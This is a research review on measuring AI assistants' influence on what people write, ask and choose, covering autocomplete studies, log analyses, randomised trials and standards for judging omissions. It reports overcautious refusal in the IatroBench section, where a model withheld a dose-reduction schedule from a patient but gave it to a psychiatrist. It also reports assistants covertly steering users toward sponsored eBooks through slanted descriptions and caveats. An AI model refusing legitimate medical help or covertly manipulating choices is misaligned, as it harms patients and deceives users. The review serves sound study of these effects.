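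It is tempting to treat these figures as the effect of a suggestion, but they aren't the product of random assignment. The assistant continues whatever the user has typed, so someone who begins a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Some topics are also popular with both people and language models. Imagine an assistant that has no influence at all, and 100 writers who could each write about friends and family or about algorithms:

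| | Suggested and written about | Only suggested | Only written about | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friends and family | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Algorithms | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Both topics together | 26 | 34 | 34 | 106 |

Half of the writers choose friends and family whether or not they see a suggestion about it, and a tenth choose algorithms whether or not they see one about that. Yet combining the two topics gives an odds ratio of (26 × 106) / (34 × 34), or 2.4. The published model includes only whether the person saw a suggestion and doesn't adjust for how popular each topic is, so popularity alone could produce a ratio as high as the 1.65 for self-written text.

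The 1.65 figure could also be too low. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about addiction has less need to write her own, and if she doesn't, this measure counts her as having written nothing about it. Bhat and colleagues call their work "not strictly causal".

A small change to the writing software would establish whether its suggestions influence what people write. Each time the writer pauses, the software could generate a suggestion and decide at random whether to display it. The hidden and displayed suggestions would both depend on what people had already typed and favour the same popular topics, so any difference in what people wrote next would come from seeing the suggestion.

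### How writers experienced the suggestions

The median person with an assistant accepted 28 of the 112 words in their finished essay. People with an assistant took about 249 seconds on average, only 20 fewer than people without one. Suggestions were on the screen for around 110 of those 249 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the control group's pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds, so they attribute the difference to reading and judging the suggestions. Some of that time might otherwise have gone into thinking of ideas.

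To learn what happened in those pauses, they had 19 more people write with one of the two assistants and interviewed them immediately afterwards while replaying the session. Several described losing their train of thought. One, who had started typing faster to keep the suggestions away, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Many stopped working out their own views and considered only whether they agreed with the suggested sentence.

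Writers could easily agree with suggestions they had not planned to write about. One had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another, who used an assistant that produced criticisms of social media, already thought it was harmful but said they would probably have given a different reason without the assistant. That is close to pure agenda-setting, because the writer's topic changed but their opinion did not.

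Rejected suggestions also influenced what people wrote about. Two people who disagreed with a suggestion wrote about its topic to argue against it. An auditor who counted only accepted text would miss this influence.

Even so, the writers felt in control because they could reject or change any sentence. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. Another saw that they had moved away from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could have taken the words back. Neither writer could choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

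### Newer experiments on writing

Later work has also found this influence on opinions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The subjects included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect isn't limited to opinions about social media.

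Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent their opinions from shifting. Suggestions changed opinions more than pre-written arguments did, which implies that something about writing with the assistant affects opinions beyond the information it supplies.

These experiments replicate the change in opinions but not the change in topics. An assistant could change which topics people write about without changing their opinions, or the reverse. The evidence on topics therefore still comes mainly from one question, an old model and two deliberately slanted assistants. A current assistant without instructions to slant its suggestions might affect topics less, because it pushes in no particular direction, or more, because people find its suggestions more useful.

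### What people ask

An assistant can also affect the questions people ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared conversational search based on a language model with conventional web search. People asked more one-sided questions when they used conversational search, and even more when the system shared their opinion.

Part of that difference may come from how people word their queries. Someone who enters "school phone ban" into a search engine reveals no opinion, but the same person might ask a chatbot "Why are phones bad for pupils?" because people tend to write to chatbots in full sentences. Whatever the reason for the wording, a system that answers the question as asked will list harms and no benefits.

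The result is now mainly of historical interest because the systems are more than two years old. Many people's ordinary search page also now includes an AI answer, so the original baseline of search without AI is disappearing. Later researchers have instead tried to widen people's questions, for instance with the MetaCues reminders.

### Which product people choose

Researchers studying shopping can record actual choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books that people saw, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average.

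The experiment had five conditions. In the first, people used a search page with the sponsored books at the top. In the second, they talked to an assistant that showed five books at a time in a swipeable row, with the sponsored one first, and used the catalogue's descriptions. In the third, the assistant had instructions to steer people strongly towards the sponsored book and wrote its own descriptions. The fourth added a warning and a "Sponsored" label to the third. In the fifth, the assistant had instructions to steer people without their noticing. People in the chat conditions were each randomly assigned one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the differences between models were not statistically significant.

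| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search, sponsored first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
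| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as favoured that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Placement alone had little effect. When the chat put a sponsored book first, 26.8 per cent of people chose it, compared with the 20 per cent expected if they had picked at random. The difference between chat and search was small enough to be chance. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that people choose whatever comes first. The AI agents in the simulated restaurant market favoured the first proposal far more strongly. Order may matter more to people in longer lists, because they can see five books in a few swipes but few would read to the end of fifty.

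### Separating what was shown from how it was argued

The rise from 26.8 to 61.2 per cent probably came from what the assistant wrote about the books, not from hiding the sponsored books' rivals. The paper's supplement reproduces the assistants' instructions, which in all four chat conditions required them to display all five books that each search returned. The software picked the sponsored book from those five at random, so the assistant couldn't favour it by searching differently. If the models followed these instructions, people in every chat condition had the same exposure to sponsored books and their rivals.

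The experiment is therefore much better evidence about persuasion than about omission. An audit of which books appeared would not distinguish the assistant that steered people from the one that didn't.

The assistant did much of its steering by giving the other books less attention. In the main persuasion condition, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about a rival. It also added caveats to rivals much more often, and described many of them flatly, without giving a reason to be interested. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the assistant used these two tactics more. Superlatives showed no such association, but the assistant used them for nearly every sponsored book, and with so little variation an association would have been hard to detect.

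These are correlations, since the model chose its tactics in response to each customer. The covert condition provides some further support. Its instructions asked for descriptions of similar length. Flat descriptions of rivals became much less common, and sponsored choices fell to 40.7 per cent. But the assistant also changed other tactics, such as tying the book to the customer's tastes, so the fall can't be attributed to length alone.

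An option can thus be on the screen and still get little consideration. If the assistant had given the daughter four paragraphs on care homes and only the words "or home care", an auditor who recorded just the names of options would count both as shown. Auditors could also record the length of each description and any caveats.

### How much the label and the cash test show

The warning and label reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15 points to an increase of 4, so they may still have had an effect. The first three conditions also ran in January 2026 and the other two in February, so people were not randomly assigned to all five in the same period. Despite these limits on the comparison, more than half of the people who had a warning and could see the labels still chose a sponsored book.

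After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion produced genuine conviction. But most people may not have cared much which book they got, since the books cost $7.40 on average and more than 60 per cent of people in every condition gave theirs up for a dollar. Someone who is nearly indifferent is probably easier to redirect than someone choosing a care home, so the figure of 61.2 per cent may not apply to decisions that matter more.

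The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let people reconsider. In the main persuasion condition, about 152 people had kept their book at first. Of these, 26, or roughly a sixth, switched to the dollar, while 5 other people switched from the dollar to the book. The 152 include people whose book had not been promoted, so the proportion who gave up their book may be higher among those the assistant had steered.

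The experiment did not follow up with participants in any condition, so someone who regretted her choice the following week or never opened the book would be counted the same as someone who loved it.

### What people can report about influence on themselves

In the main persuasion condition, only 22.3 per cent of people said they had noticed any bias. When those people named the books they thought were being promoted, on average 80 per cent of their picks were sponsored. In the two placement conditions, where the steering was weaker, around 11 per cent reported bias, and their picks were not much better than guesses.

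These answers depend on the question's use of the word "bias". Someone who had seen a "Sponsored" label might not call an openly labelled promotion biased, so the 39.9 per cent who reported bias in the labelled condition are not the only people who saw the labels.

Researchers can combine such reports with random assignment to show that some people were influenced without noticing. Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points over placement in the chat, so it redirected at least 34 people in every 100. Only 22 in 100 reported bias. Even if all 22 were among those redirected, at least 12 more in every 100 chose a different book because of the persuasion and did not report bias. Sampling error could lower this minimum to a few in 100, but the true number could also be much higher.

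Comparing only the people who noticed nothing with the placement group would be the wrong way to look for the same thing. People who notice bias may be more sceptical or attentive, so removing them leaves a sample that is no longer random.

Satisfaction ratings are even less informative. People rated their overall experience 4.16 out of 5 with both the assistant that only put the sponsored book first and the one that steered them. They were also about equally confident that their book suited them, so these surveys would give a company no reason to prefer either assistant.

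Self-reports are most useful for describing an experience and suggesting how an influence works. Without the interviews, Bhat and colleagues would have had little reason to suspect that a rejected suggestion can still set the topic. Self-reports are less reliable for establishing whether an influence occurred, because that depends on what the person would have done otherwise, which neither they nor the researcher can observe.

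Interviews are likely to reveal topics that suggestions added more readily than topics they displaced. One writer said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech alone, and the replay could show when a suggestion first raised them. The interviewers also asked people what they had been planning to write when a suggestion appeared, but this recovers only ideas that had already formed, and many had not formed after a two-second pause.

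## Measuring influence in everyday use and over time

In the writing and eBook experiments, participants spent a few minutes on a task researchers had set. Conversation logs cover months or years of use by people who had their own reasons for asking. They record exposure well, but most uptake and displacement happen outside them. A log of the daughter's conversation would show that the assistant listed kinds of residential care, that she asked about costs, and that home care never came up. It wouldn't show that she had thought of home care without mentioning it, that she looked up stairlifts on Google that evening, or that her brother talked her out of the move a month later.

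### When the conversation stops

In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), Tannenbaum examined 67 conversations from 2023 to 2025 in which someone wanted help with a purchase, usually a place to stay. The assistants suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. In 49 of the 67, the user wrote nothing more about the purchase after receiving advice. The other 18 users sent 47 more messages, mostly asking about prices, practical details or more options. None of them reported buying anything, committed to buying or gave up on the purchase. One user rejected the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away, but didn't say whether they still planned to travel.

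A user who stops replying may have booked the first hotel on the list, asked a friend instead, or closed the window because the answer was useless. The share of these users who took the advice is 73 per cent if a researcher counts silence as acceptance, but zero if only explicit statements count. The true share who bought something could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Longer conversations don't resolve this uncertainty either, since 5 of the 23 users who wrote again had changed the subject.

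The percentages are weak evidence about shoppers in general. The conversations came from a database owned by Aiso, a company that Tannenbaum founded to help brands become more visible in AI answers, and an AI assistant labelled them without independent human checks. But the argument about silence doesn't depend on how typical the conversations are.

Following up with users would narrow the range. Suppose a researcher later reached 50 of the 67 users and found that 20 had bought something. Depending on what the other 17 did, the share of users who bought something would be between 30 per cent (20/67) and 55 per cent (37/67). Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many would have bought the same thing without the assistant.

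Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5 per cent of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something based on a chatbot's recommendation. That figure covers all of a person's conversations, so it could be this high even if assistants rarely affect any particular purchase. If someone has 20 conversations about shopping, and each has an independent 4.2 per cent chance of leading to a purchase, the chance that at least one does is about 58 per cent.

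Browsing records can show some of what people do next. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of these records from 900 American adults to study AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above many search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in only about 1 per cent of cases, and they were more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary. They may have stopped because the summary answered their question or because they gave up. Google also shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, so the type of question could explain part of the difference.

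### Asking people which issues matter

Agenda-setting researchers can ask people about their priorities instead of inferring them from behaviour. In *Hey Google, What is in the News?*, Resendez and colleagues (2025) asked 352 people in the Netherlands to list the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news, for seven days in October 2021. The researchers grouped participants by their main source of news: 112 used Google Assistant (a voice assistant), 126 used Facebook and 114 used the website of NOS, a public broadcaster.

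Each day, the researchers listed the five issues that participants had mentioned most and checked whether each person's answers were on the list. Google Assistant users tended to agree with the list less than Facebook users or NOS readers did, and the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected Google Assistant users to fall between the two, with NOS readers agreeing most.

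Google Assistant may have introduced its users to less common issues, or it may have given them less news. Resendez and colleagues did not record what people heard, so they couldn't compare it with what people listed. Participants also chose their own sources, and people who rely on a voice assistant for news may differ from NOS readers in ways that adjusting for age, education and political interest doesn't capture. Finally, the Google Assistant of 2021 delivered snippets from news outlets, whereas current chatbots write their own answers. The study is a useful model for measuring salience among users, but it provides little evidence about today's assistants.

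### Why a wider range of topics is hard to interpret

The best dataset for studying how people's use of ChatGPT changes is InVivoGPT, a collection of about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited 300 people who requested their chat histories from OpenAI and donated them.

The researchers used Shannon diversity to measure how varied each person's topics were. This is the logarithm of the effective number that Wright and colleagues calculated for claims. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If they used natural logarithms, that is equivalent to an increase from 2.7 to 5.5 equally common topics.

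People's ChatGPT logs can cover more topics over time even if ChatGPT has not broadened their interests. For example, a man might think about eight topics a month. In 2024 he asks ChatGPT about three of them and takes the rest to a search engine, his doctor or his wife. In 2025 he asks ChatGPT about six. The number of topics in his log has doubled, although he still thinks about the same eight. If he had stopped thinking about the other two, his log would look the same even though his interests had narrowed.

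The rise could also come from new features, growing familiarity with the product, or more frequent use, since someone who has two conversations a month can't cover five topics. The donors also aren't typical users, because each had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes anyone who tried ChatGPT for one task and left. GPT-4o assigned the topics, and its labels were correct for 70 per cent of the 50 conversations the researchers checked.

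A comparison group of people who don't use ChatGPT would help, but they would have no chat logs to study. Researchers would need an outcome they can measure in both groups, such as answers to a monthly survey on what people have been thinking about or trying to decide.

Karnam and colleagues also found that the assistant ended its message with a question or suggestion in 42.9 per cent of exchanges, and that users went along with these 43 per cent of the time. The share of conversations in which the user did so at least once rose from about 11 per cent before the release of GPT-4o to almost 50 per cent after it.

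This measure is about as close to uptake as a log can get, but it is broad. When the daughter tells the assistant which town she prefers, she counts as following its lead, just as she would if she took up a topic that had never occurred to her. Longer conversations also give users more chances to follow the assistant's lead. If they do so in 18.3 per cent of exchanges, the overall average, and each exchange is independent, they will do so at least once in 45 per cent of conversations with three chances and 70 per cent of those with six.

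### A randomised trial of ChatGPT's design

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe a trial with comparison groups, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text only, a voice with a neutral, professional personality, or a voice with a more engaging personality. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, discuss non-personal topics or choose their own.

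Among people who chose their own topics, those with the engaging voice used ChatGPT more for casual conversation and small talk, and less for factual questions. This result does not apply to voice in general. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same trial with all three kinds of task combined. In that analysis, people with the neutral voice had more conversations about advice and explanations than people with the engaging voice.

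Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is fairly direct evidence that a product's design can change what people use it for. It is weaker evidence that design changes which topics people raise, because a language model labelled each conversation from a summary of the whole exchange, including ChatGPT's side. If someone asked a factual question and the engaging voice turned the reply into a chat, the label could change even though the user had raised the same topic. Classifying only the opening message of each conversation would avoid this problem.

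The categories also describe kinds of use, such as small talk or fact-based queries, so they don't show whether anyone thought about different public issues or considered different options. The two voices differed from text in medium and personality, and the topic analysis was exploratory. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 completed the study. If the engaging voice kept talkative people in the study while others dropped out, that alone could have produced more small talk. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show what people would have thought about without it.

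The trial shows why comparing logs from different versions of a product can mislead. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signals that Phang and colleagues looked for were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. When they randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice increased these signals. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similarly, people who want to explore a subject may choose the version that best suits exploration, and that version's logs would then look broader even if it had no effect.

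### Comparisons in everyday use

Researchers can build a comparison into ordinary use in several ways:

| Design | What they compare | Who has the data | What privacy allows | Bias that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random holdout | Users with a feature and a random group without it | The company | Automated counts across users; close reading with consent | Decisions made elsewhere are missing, and users influence one another |
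| Staggered release | Changes in places that have the feature and places still waiting for it | The company, or outsiders who run surveys | Totals by place and date | The places might have changed differently anyway |
| Random encouragement | People invited to use an assistant and people not invited | The researchers | Whatever participants agree to share | The invitation may affect people directly |
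| Linked diaries | A person's notes, conversations and browsing over time | Volunteers, who share copies | Detailed records, with consent | Keeping a diary can change what people consider |

Before launching an AI search feature in 2024, The Washington Post randomly withheld it from some readers. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) analysed searches by 37,561 readers over 38 days. Readers without the feature saw ordinary search results, while the others also saw an AI answer above the results, citing up to five articles from the same archive.

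The researchers counted an AI answer as consumed if it appeared on the screen. By that measure, each reader's effective number of topics rose from 4.58 to 5.55, and the number for each group as a whole rose from 44.4 to 46.4. Readers also had more topics in common. But when the researchers counted only the articles people opened, they found no significant difference in how concentrated each reader's topics were. They also found no evidence that people with AI answers searched for less popular topics. The feature broadened exposure, but the study doesn't show whether readers pursued the additional topics.

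The figures for individual readers have another weakness, which is that they include only people who consumed at least two articles or AI answers. Someone who searched twice without opening anything would be left out of the ordinary group but included in the AI group, because they had been shown two answers. The readers being compared may therefore differ between the groups, even though people were assigned at random. The whole-group figures don't have this problem, and they show a much smaller rise. The newspaper also assigned people by browser cookie, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could have been in both groups.

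An AI company could use a holdout to test whether suggested questions influence the topics users raise. For example, it could hide the suggestions from a random 5 per cent of users for six months, then compare the topics each group raises in its own words. It shouldn't count clicks on the suggestions, because only one group can click on them.

When an assistant is released in some places before others, researchers use the places still waiting as the comparison. Suppose the share of families who consider home care falls from 30 to 24 per cent in a region that gets a new assistant, and from 31 to 29 per cent in a region that doesn't. The estimated effect is a fall of 4 percentage points, the first change minus the second. This assumes that the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is doubtful when a company releases a product first where it expects the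 most demand, as companies often do, and choosing the order at random would make it more plausible.

*In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) had all 18 participants search without suggestions for a week and then with them for two weeks. If they all had a deadline in the second week, researchers could not distinguish its effect on their searches from the effect of the suggestions. Turning on the suggestions a week later for a random half of the participants would have separated the two effects.

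Outside researchers who can't withhold a feature can instead encourage people to use an assistant, for example by giving a random half of families a free subscription and a short lesson. If 70 per cent of the encouraged families use an assistant and 40 per cent of the others do, the encouragement has increased use by 30 points. If 28 per cent of the encouraged families consider home care, compared with 31 per cent of the others, dividing the 3-point fall by 0.3 gives an effect of −10 points among families who used an assistant because of the encouragement. The estimate doesn't cover people who would have used one anyway, who may be the heaviest users. The lesson also must not mention care options, or it could change what families consider even if they never open the assistant.

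Diaries can capture options that people consider but the other records miss. If the daughter wrote down each evening which options she had in mind, and shared her conversations and browsing history, a researcher could see home care disappear from her notes after Tuesday's conversation. But a phone call with her brother might have been the cause. Combining diaries with random encouragement would provide a comparison group, and asking some families to write only at the end would show whether keeping a diary changed the result.

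### Who can see the conversations

Companies can analyse private conversations without anyone reading them. To study ordinary ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and kept only the labels. A company could use a similar method to measure how often its assistant omits an option. For example, it could count how many conversations about care homes mention home care, and how often the assistant, rather than the user, raised it first. It could publish those totals without releasing any text.

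However, classifiers detect only topics specified in advance, and researchers who can't read the conversations have trouble checking the labels. Researchers can read donated conversations and reclassify them later, but the donors are volunteers. The conversations may also reveal other people's private information. The daughter can consent to share her own messages, but those messages describe her mother's falls and finances. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file containing users' profile details, stored the conversations on secure servers and plan to delete them within three years of completing the research.

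Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. Asking for consent makes an experiment less representative, because the people who agree may differ from those who don't. It may also make participants more alert to the influence the researchers want to measure.

### Effects too slow or too widespread for a trial

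Longer studies need a comparison group too. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. Some used an assistant that remembered earlier conversations or had information about them from a survey, and others used one that started afresh each day. People's views of the assistant's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it. If everyone had used a personalised assistant, the researchers could easily have attributed those changes to personalisation.

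*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,400 people, including a comparison group without AI. The other participants had 12 conversations with AI about personal problems and reported, among other things, what they did as a result of the advice. The comparison group completed only the surveys at the beginning and end. Some of the difference between the groups could therefore come from thinking about personal problems 12 times rather than from using an assistant. Asking the comparison group to write about the same problems would address this.

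Three or four weeks may still be too short. If regular use of an assistant lowered the share of people who consider home care by 0.2 percentage points a month, the loss would reach 12 points after five years. But a one-month trial with 1,000 people in each group would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and detecting a 0.2-point difference would take roughly 800,000 people per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a trial that large, but an academic team would have to follow people for years, while the assistant kept changing.

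Even a very large, long trial can miss an effect that also reaches the holdout group, the people without the assistant. If most families ask assistants about care, journalists may write more about the options those families mention, and home care agencies may close for lack of customers. People in the holdout group would then hear less about home care too. Suppose 30 per cent of families considered home care before assistants became common, and a few years later 23 per cent of users and 25 per cent of the holdout group do. The trial would show an effect of 2 points, even if assistants had caused the entire 7-point fall among users.

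To detect this, researchers would have to compare whole towns or countries, or track the same population over many years. They could ask a new random sample the same open-ended question every year, without mentioning assistants, and record how many people name each option. A fall in the number who name home care could still have other causes, such as higher prices or a shortage of carers. The best time to start is before nearly everyone uses an assistant, because researchers can't collect the earlier answers later.

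## Deciding whether a measured influence is a fault

Suppose a large trial finds that an assistant lowers the share of people who consider home care by 7 percentage points. That result doesn't by itself show a fault in the assistant, because any answer short enough to read makes some options more likely to come to mind than others. A trial of a good family doctor would find effects too.

Much of what an assistant leaves out should be left out. If 5 per cent of people choosing care for a parent are considering a fraudulent investment scheme, and an assistant that never mentions it lowers that to 2 per cent, the displacement has helped them. It also helps when people stop considering benefits that don't exist or care homes that have closed, so auditors need to check validity as well as coverage.

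Short lists may also help people choose. Looking through a list takes effort even when it doesn't overload anyone, which is reason enough to keep it short for a user who has said clearly what she wants. Dong and colleagues also cite Iyengar and Lepper (2000) for the claim that very large sets overload people and lead to worse decisions, but that effect isn't dependable. Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments in 2010 and found an average effect close to zero.

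Developers also train assistants to withhold information that could hurt someone. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measured the harm this caution does in 60 medical scenarios, most of them written so that good advice conflicts with a model's safety training. In one, a patient on a high dose of alprazolam (Xanax) has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but refused in all five answers to give a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave a schedule in all five. The refusal is at least visible, unlike the missing home care, and there is some justification for it, because ten days is too short to come off the drug safely.

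Evaluators can't settle such cases by asking whether anybody intended the influence. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that a model may mislead people without any identifiable human intention behind it. Evaluators therefore need another standard, and the candidates include endorsement, informed deliberation, relevance and impartiality.

### Endorsement

An influence seems harmless if the people it affected don't mind once they know about it. When a daughter uses an assistant to help choose care for her mother, the two of them have to live with the decision, so their acceptance should count for more than an auditor's opinion. Researchers can test for acceptance by telling users what the assistant left out and why, then asking whether they accept the omission. The reason has to be included because users will react differently to "we keep answers to three options" than to "a chain of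 care homes paid us".

When Salvi and colleagues revealed which eBooks their assistant had promoted, few people changed their minds about keeping theirs, but people may keep a free book without approving of how the assistant steered their choice. Researchers who have only transcripts can look for a weaker sign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, codes whether the AI introduces a value premise the user hasn't endorsed or reflects values the user has already expressed. The daughter never said that safety matters more to her mother than staying in her own house, so an assistant that assumes this in its answer is introducing the premise itself.

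People may endorse an influence because of the influence itself. Once the daughter has spent a week visiting care homes and has paid a deposit, she has a strong reason to say that home care would never have worked. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI, holds that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy, and that disclosure alone is therefore not enough. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by describing the omission to people who face the same decision but haven't used the assistant.

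### Taking importance on trust

How much acceptance means also depends on why the selection influenced people. Pingree and Stoycheff (2013), in *Differentiating cueing from reasoning in agenda-setting effects*, distinguish two ways news can make an issue seem important. In *agenda cueing*, people infer that an issue matters simply because the news covers it. In *agenda reasoning*, they respond to the reasons the stories give. To separate the two, the researchers showed people a summary of recent coverage instead of the coverage itself, and varied the amount of coverage and the reasons independently.

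Cues without reasons had more influence on people with high *gatekeeping trust*, the belief that journalists choose stories by how important the problems are. Among people with low gatekeeping trust, cues had more influence when they came with reasons. A follow-up, *Agenda Cueing Effects of News and Social Media* (2018), found that cues from the news had significant effects on five of six issues, and cues from Twitter on four of six.

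Bryanov (2023), in *Delegating Issue Importance Judgments*, tested cues in a setting closer to everyday use. He showed 785 people screenshots of a Google News feed with 24 headlines. Six were about either abortion or drug abuse, and none were about the other issue. Participants could not open the articles. Afterwards, 10.8 per cent listed the issue they had seen among the country's most important problems, and 4.6 per cent listed the omitted one. In a second test, both issues appeared, and changing their order made no overall difference (about 32 and 31 per cent). Leaving an issue out may therefore matter more than ranking it low, although the two tests used different issues, and Bryanov suspects that people didn't read the order as a ranking.

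When a woman asks an assistant about residential care for her mother and it lists three kinds, the list is a cue that these are the important options. If the assistant adds that a sheltered flat suits someone who can cook but shouldn't live far from help, it gives a reason, which she can check against what she knows about her mother. Relying on cues is reasonable, as patients often do with doctors, but only if the source selects options by importance. A model may simply list the options its training text mentions most. An evaluator could randomly select some users and tell them how the assistant chose its list. If the list influences those users less, the others were probably trusting a judgement of importance that the assistant never made.

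### Informed deliberation

An evaluator can compare the assistant's influence with that of a process most people consider fair, instead of asking users what they accept. One such process is the *deliberative poll*, which James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answer questions about policy, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. They then answer the same questions again. People may agree that this is a legitimate way to change opinions even if they disagree about which way opinions should change.

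In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used this as a standard for AI. They took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, covering voting, climate and energy, taxes and benefits, and the design of chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and one of 12 topics. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model and the rest discussed travel with it. Everyone gave their views on the proposals before and after the conversation.

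Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with an AI. The association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among the people who talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot or answering twice doesn't explain it. They also found no reliable differences between the six models.

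The resemblance had limits. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by an average of 0.31 points in the original polls but widened by 0.03 points after the AI conversations, a change that could easily be chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, but they didn't test this. The association also doesn't show that the conversations moved opinion as far as deliberation did. The suggested opening message asked the model to help participants explore their own views as a discussion partner, which probably produced more balanced conversations than most people have.

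DeliberationBench measures views on proposals that the researchers showed everyone, so it can't detect options that an assistant leaves out. Researchers could extend its idea to what people consider by asking a panel of families to list the options they have in mind before and after a deliberation about care. If the share who list home care rises from 30 to 55 per cent after deliberation but falls from 30 to 23 per cent after using an assistant, the assistant is moving people in the opposite direction from balanced discussion.

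But the panel needs a briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that no choice of briefing material is free of bias. This bias is a much bigger problem when the study measures which topics people think of than when the panel judges fixed proposals, because the topics in the briefing would largely determine which ones panellists consider. If the briefing left out home care, the panel's results might appear to vindicate the assistant. Letting panellists add topics would help. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that a model could do better than a poll, so they advise developers not to train models to match the results and would instead examine large differences one by one.

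### Relevance

An omission matters most if the missing item would have changed a well-informed decision. British courts have had to decide who judges this when doctors don't mention a treatment. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a 39-year-old man who went into hospital with chest pain. His cardiologist didn't mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was no longer in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after going home. His family argued that he would have taken the drug if she had mentioned it, and would have lived.

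The court found that the doctor hadn't been negligent. A doctor may leave out a treatment she considers unreasonable for the patient if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her. In the court's example, a diagnosis has ten possible treatments and the doctor rules out six on these grounds. She needn't mention those six, but she must explain the other four, including the three she doesn't recommend, and the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. One of the court's reasons was to avoid bombarding patients with information.

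The ruling is about doctors' legal duties, but an evaluator could use the same test by asking clinicians to list the reasonable options for each case and checking which ones the assistant leaves out. Several medical evaluations already do something similar. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) uses real written consultations between doctors and specialists. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), that benchmark found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6 per cent of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), models omitted 19.3 per cent of treatment decisions and got 3.2 per cent wrong. But for staging, which establishes how far a cancer has spread, they omitted 3.1 per cent and got 48.2 per cent wrong.

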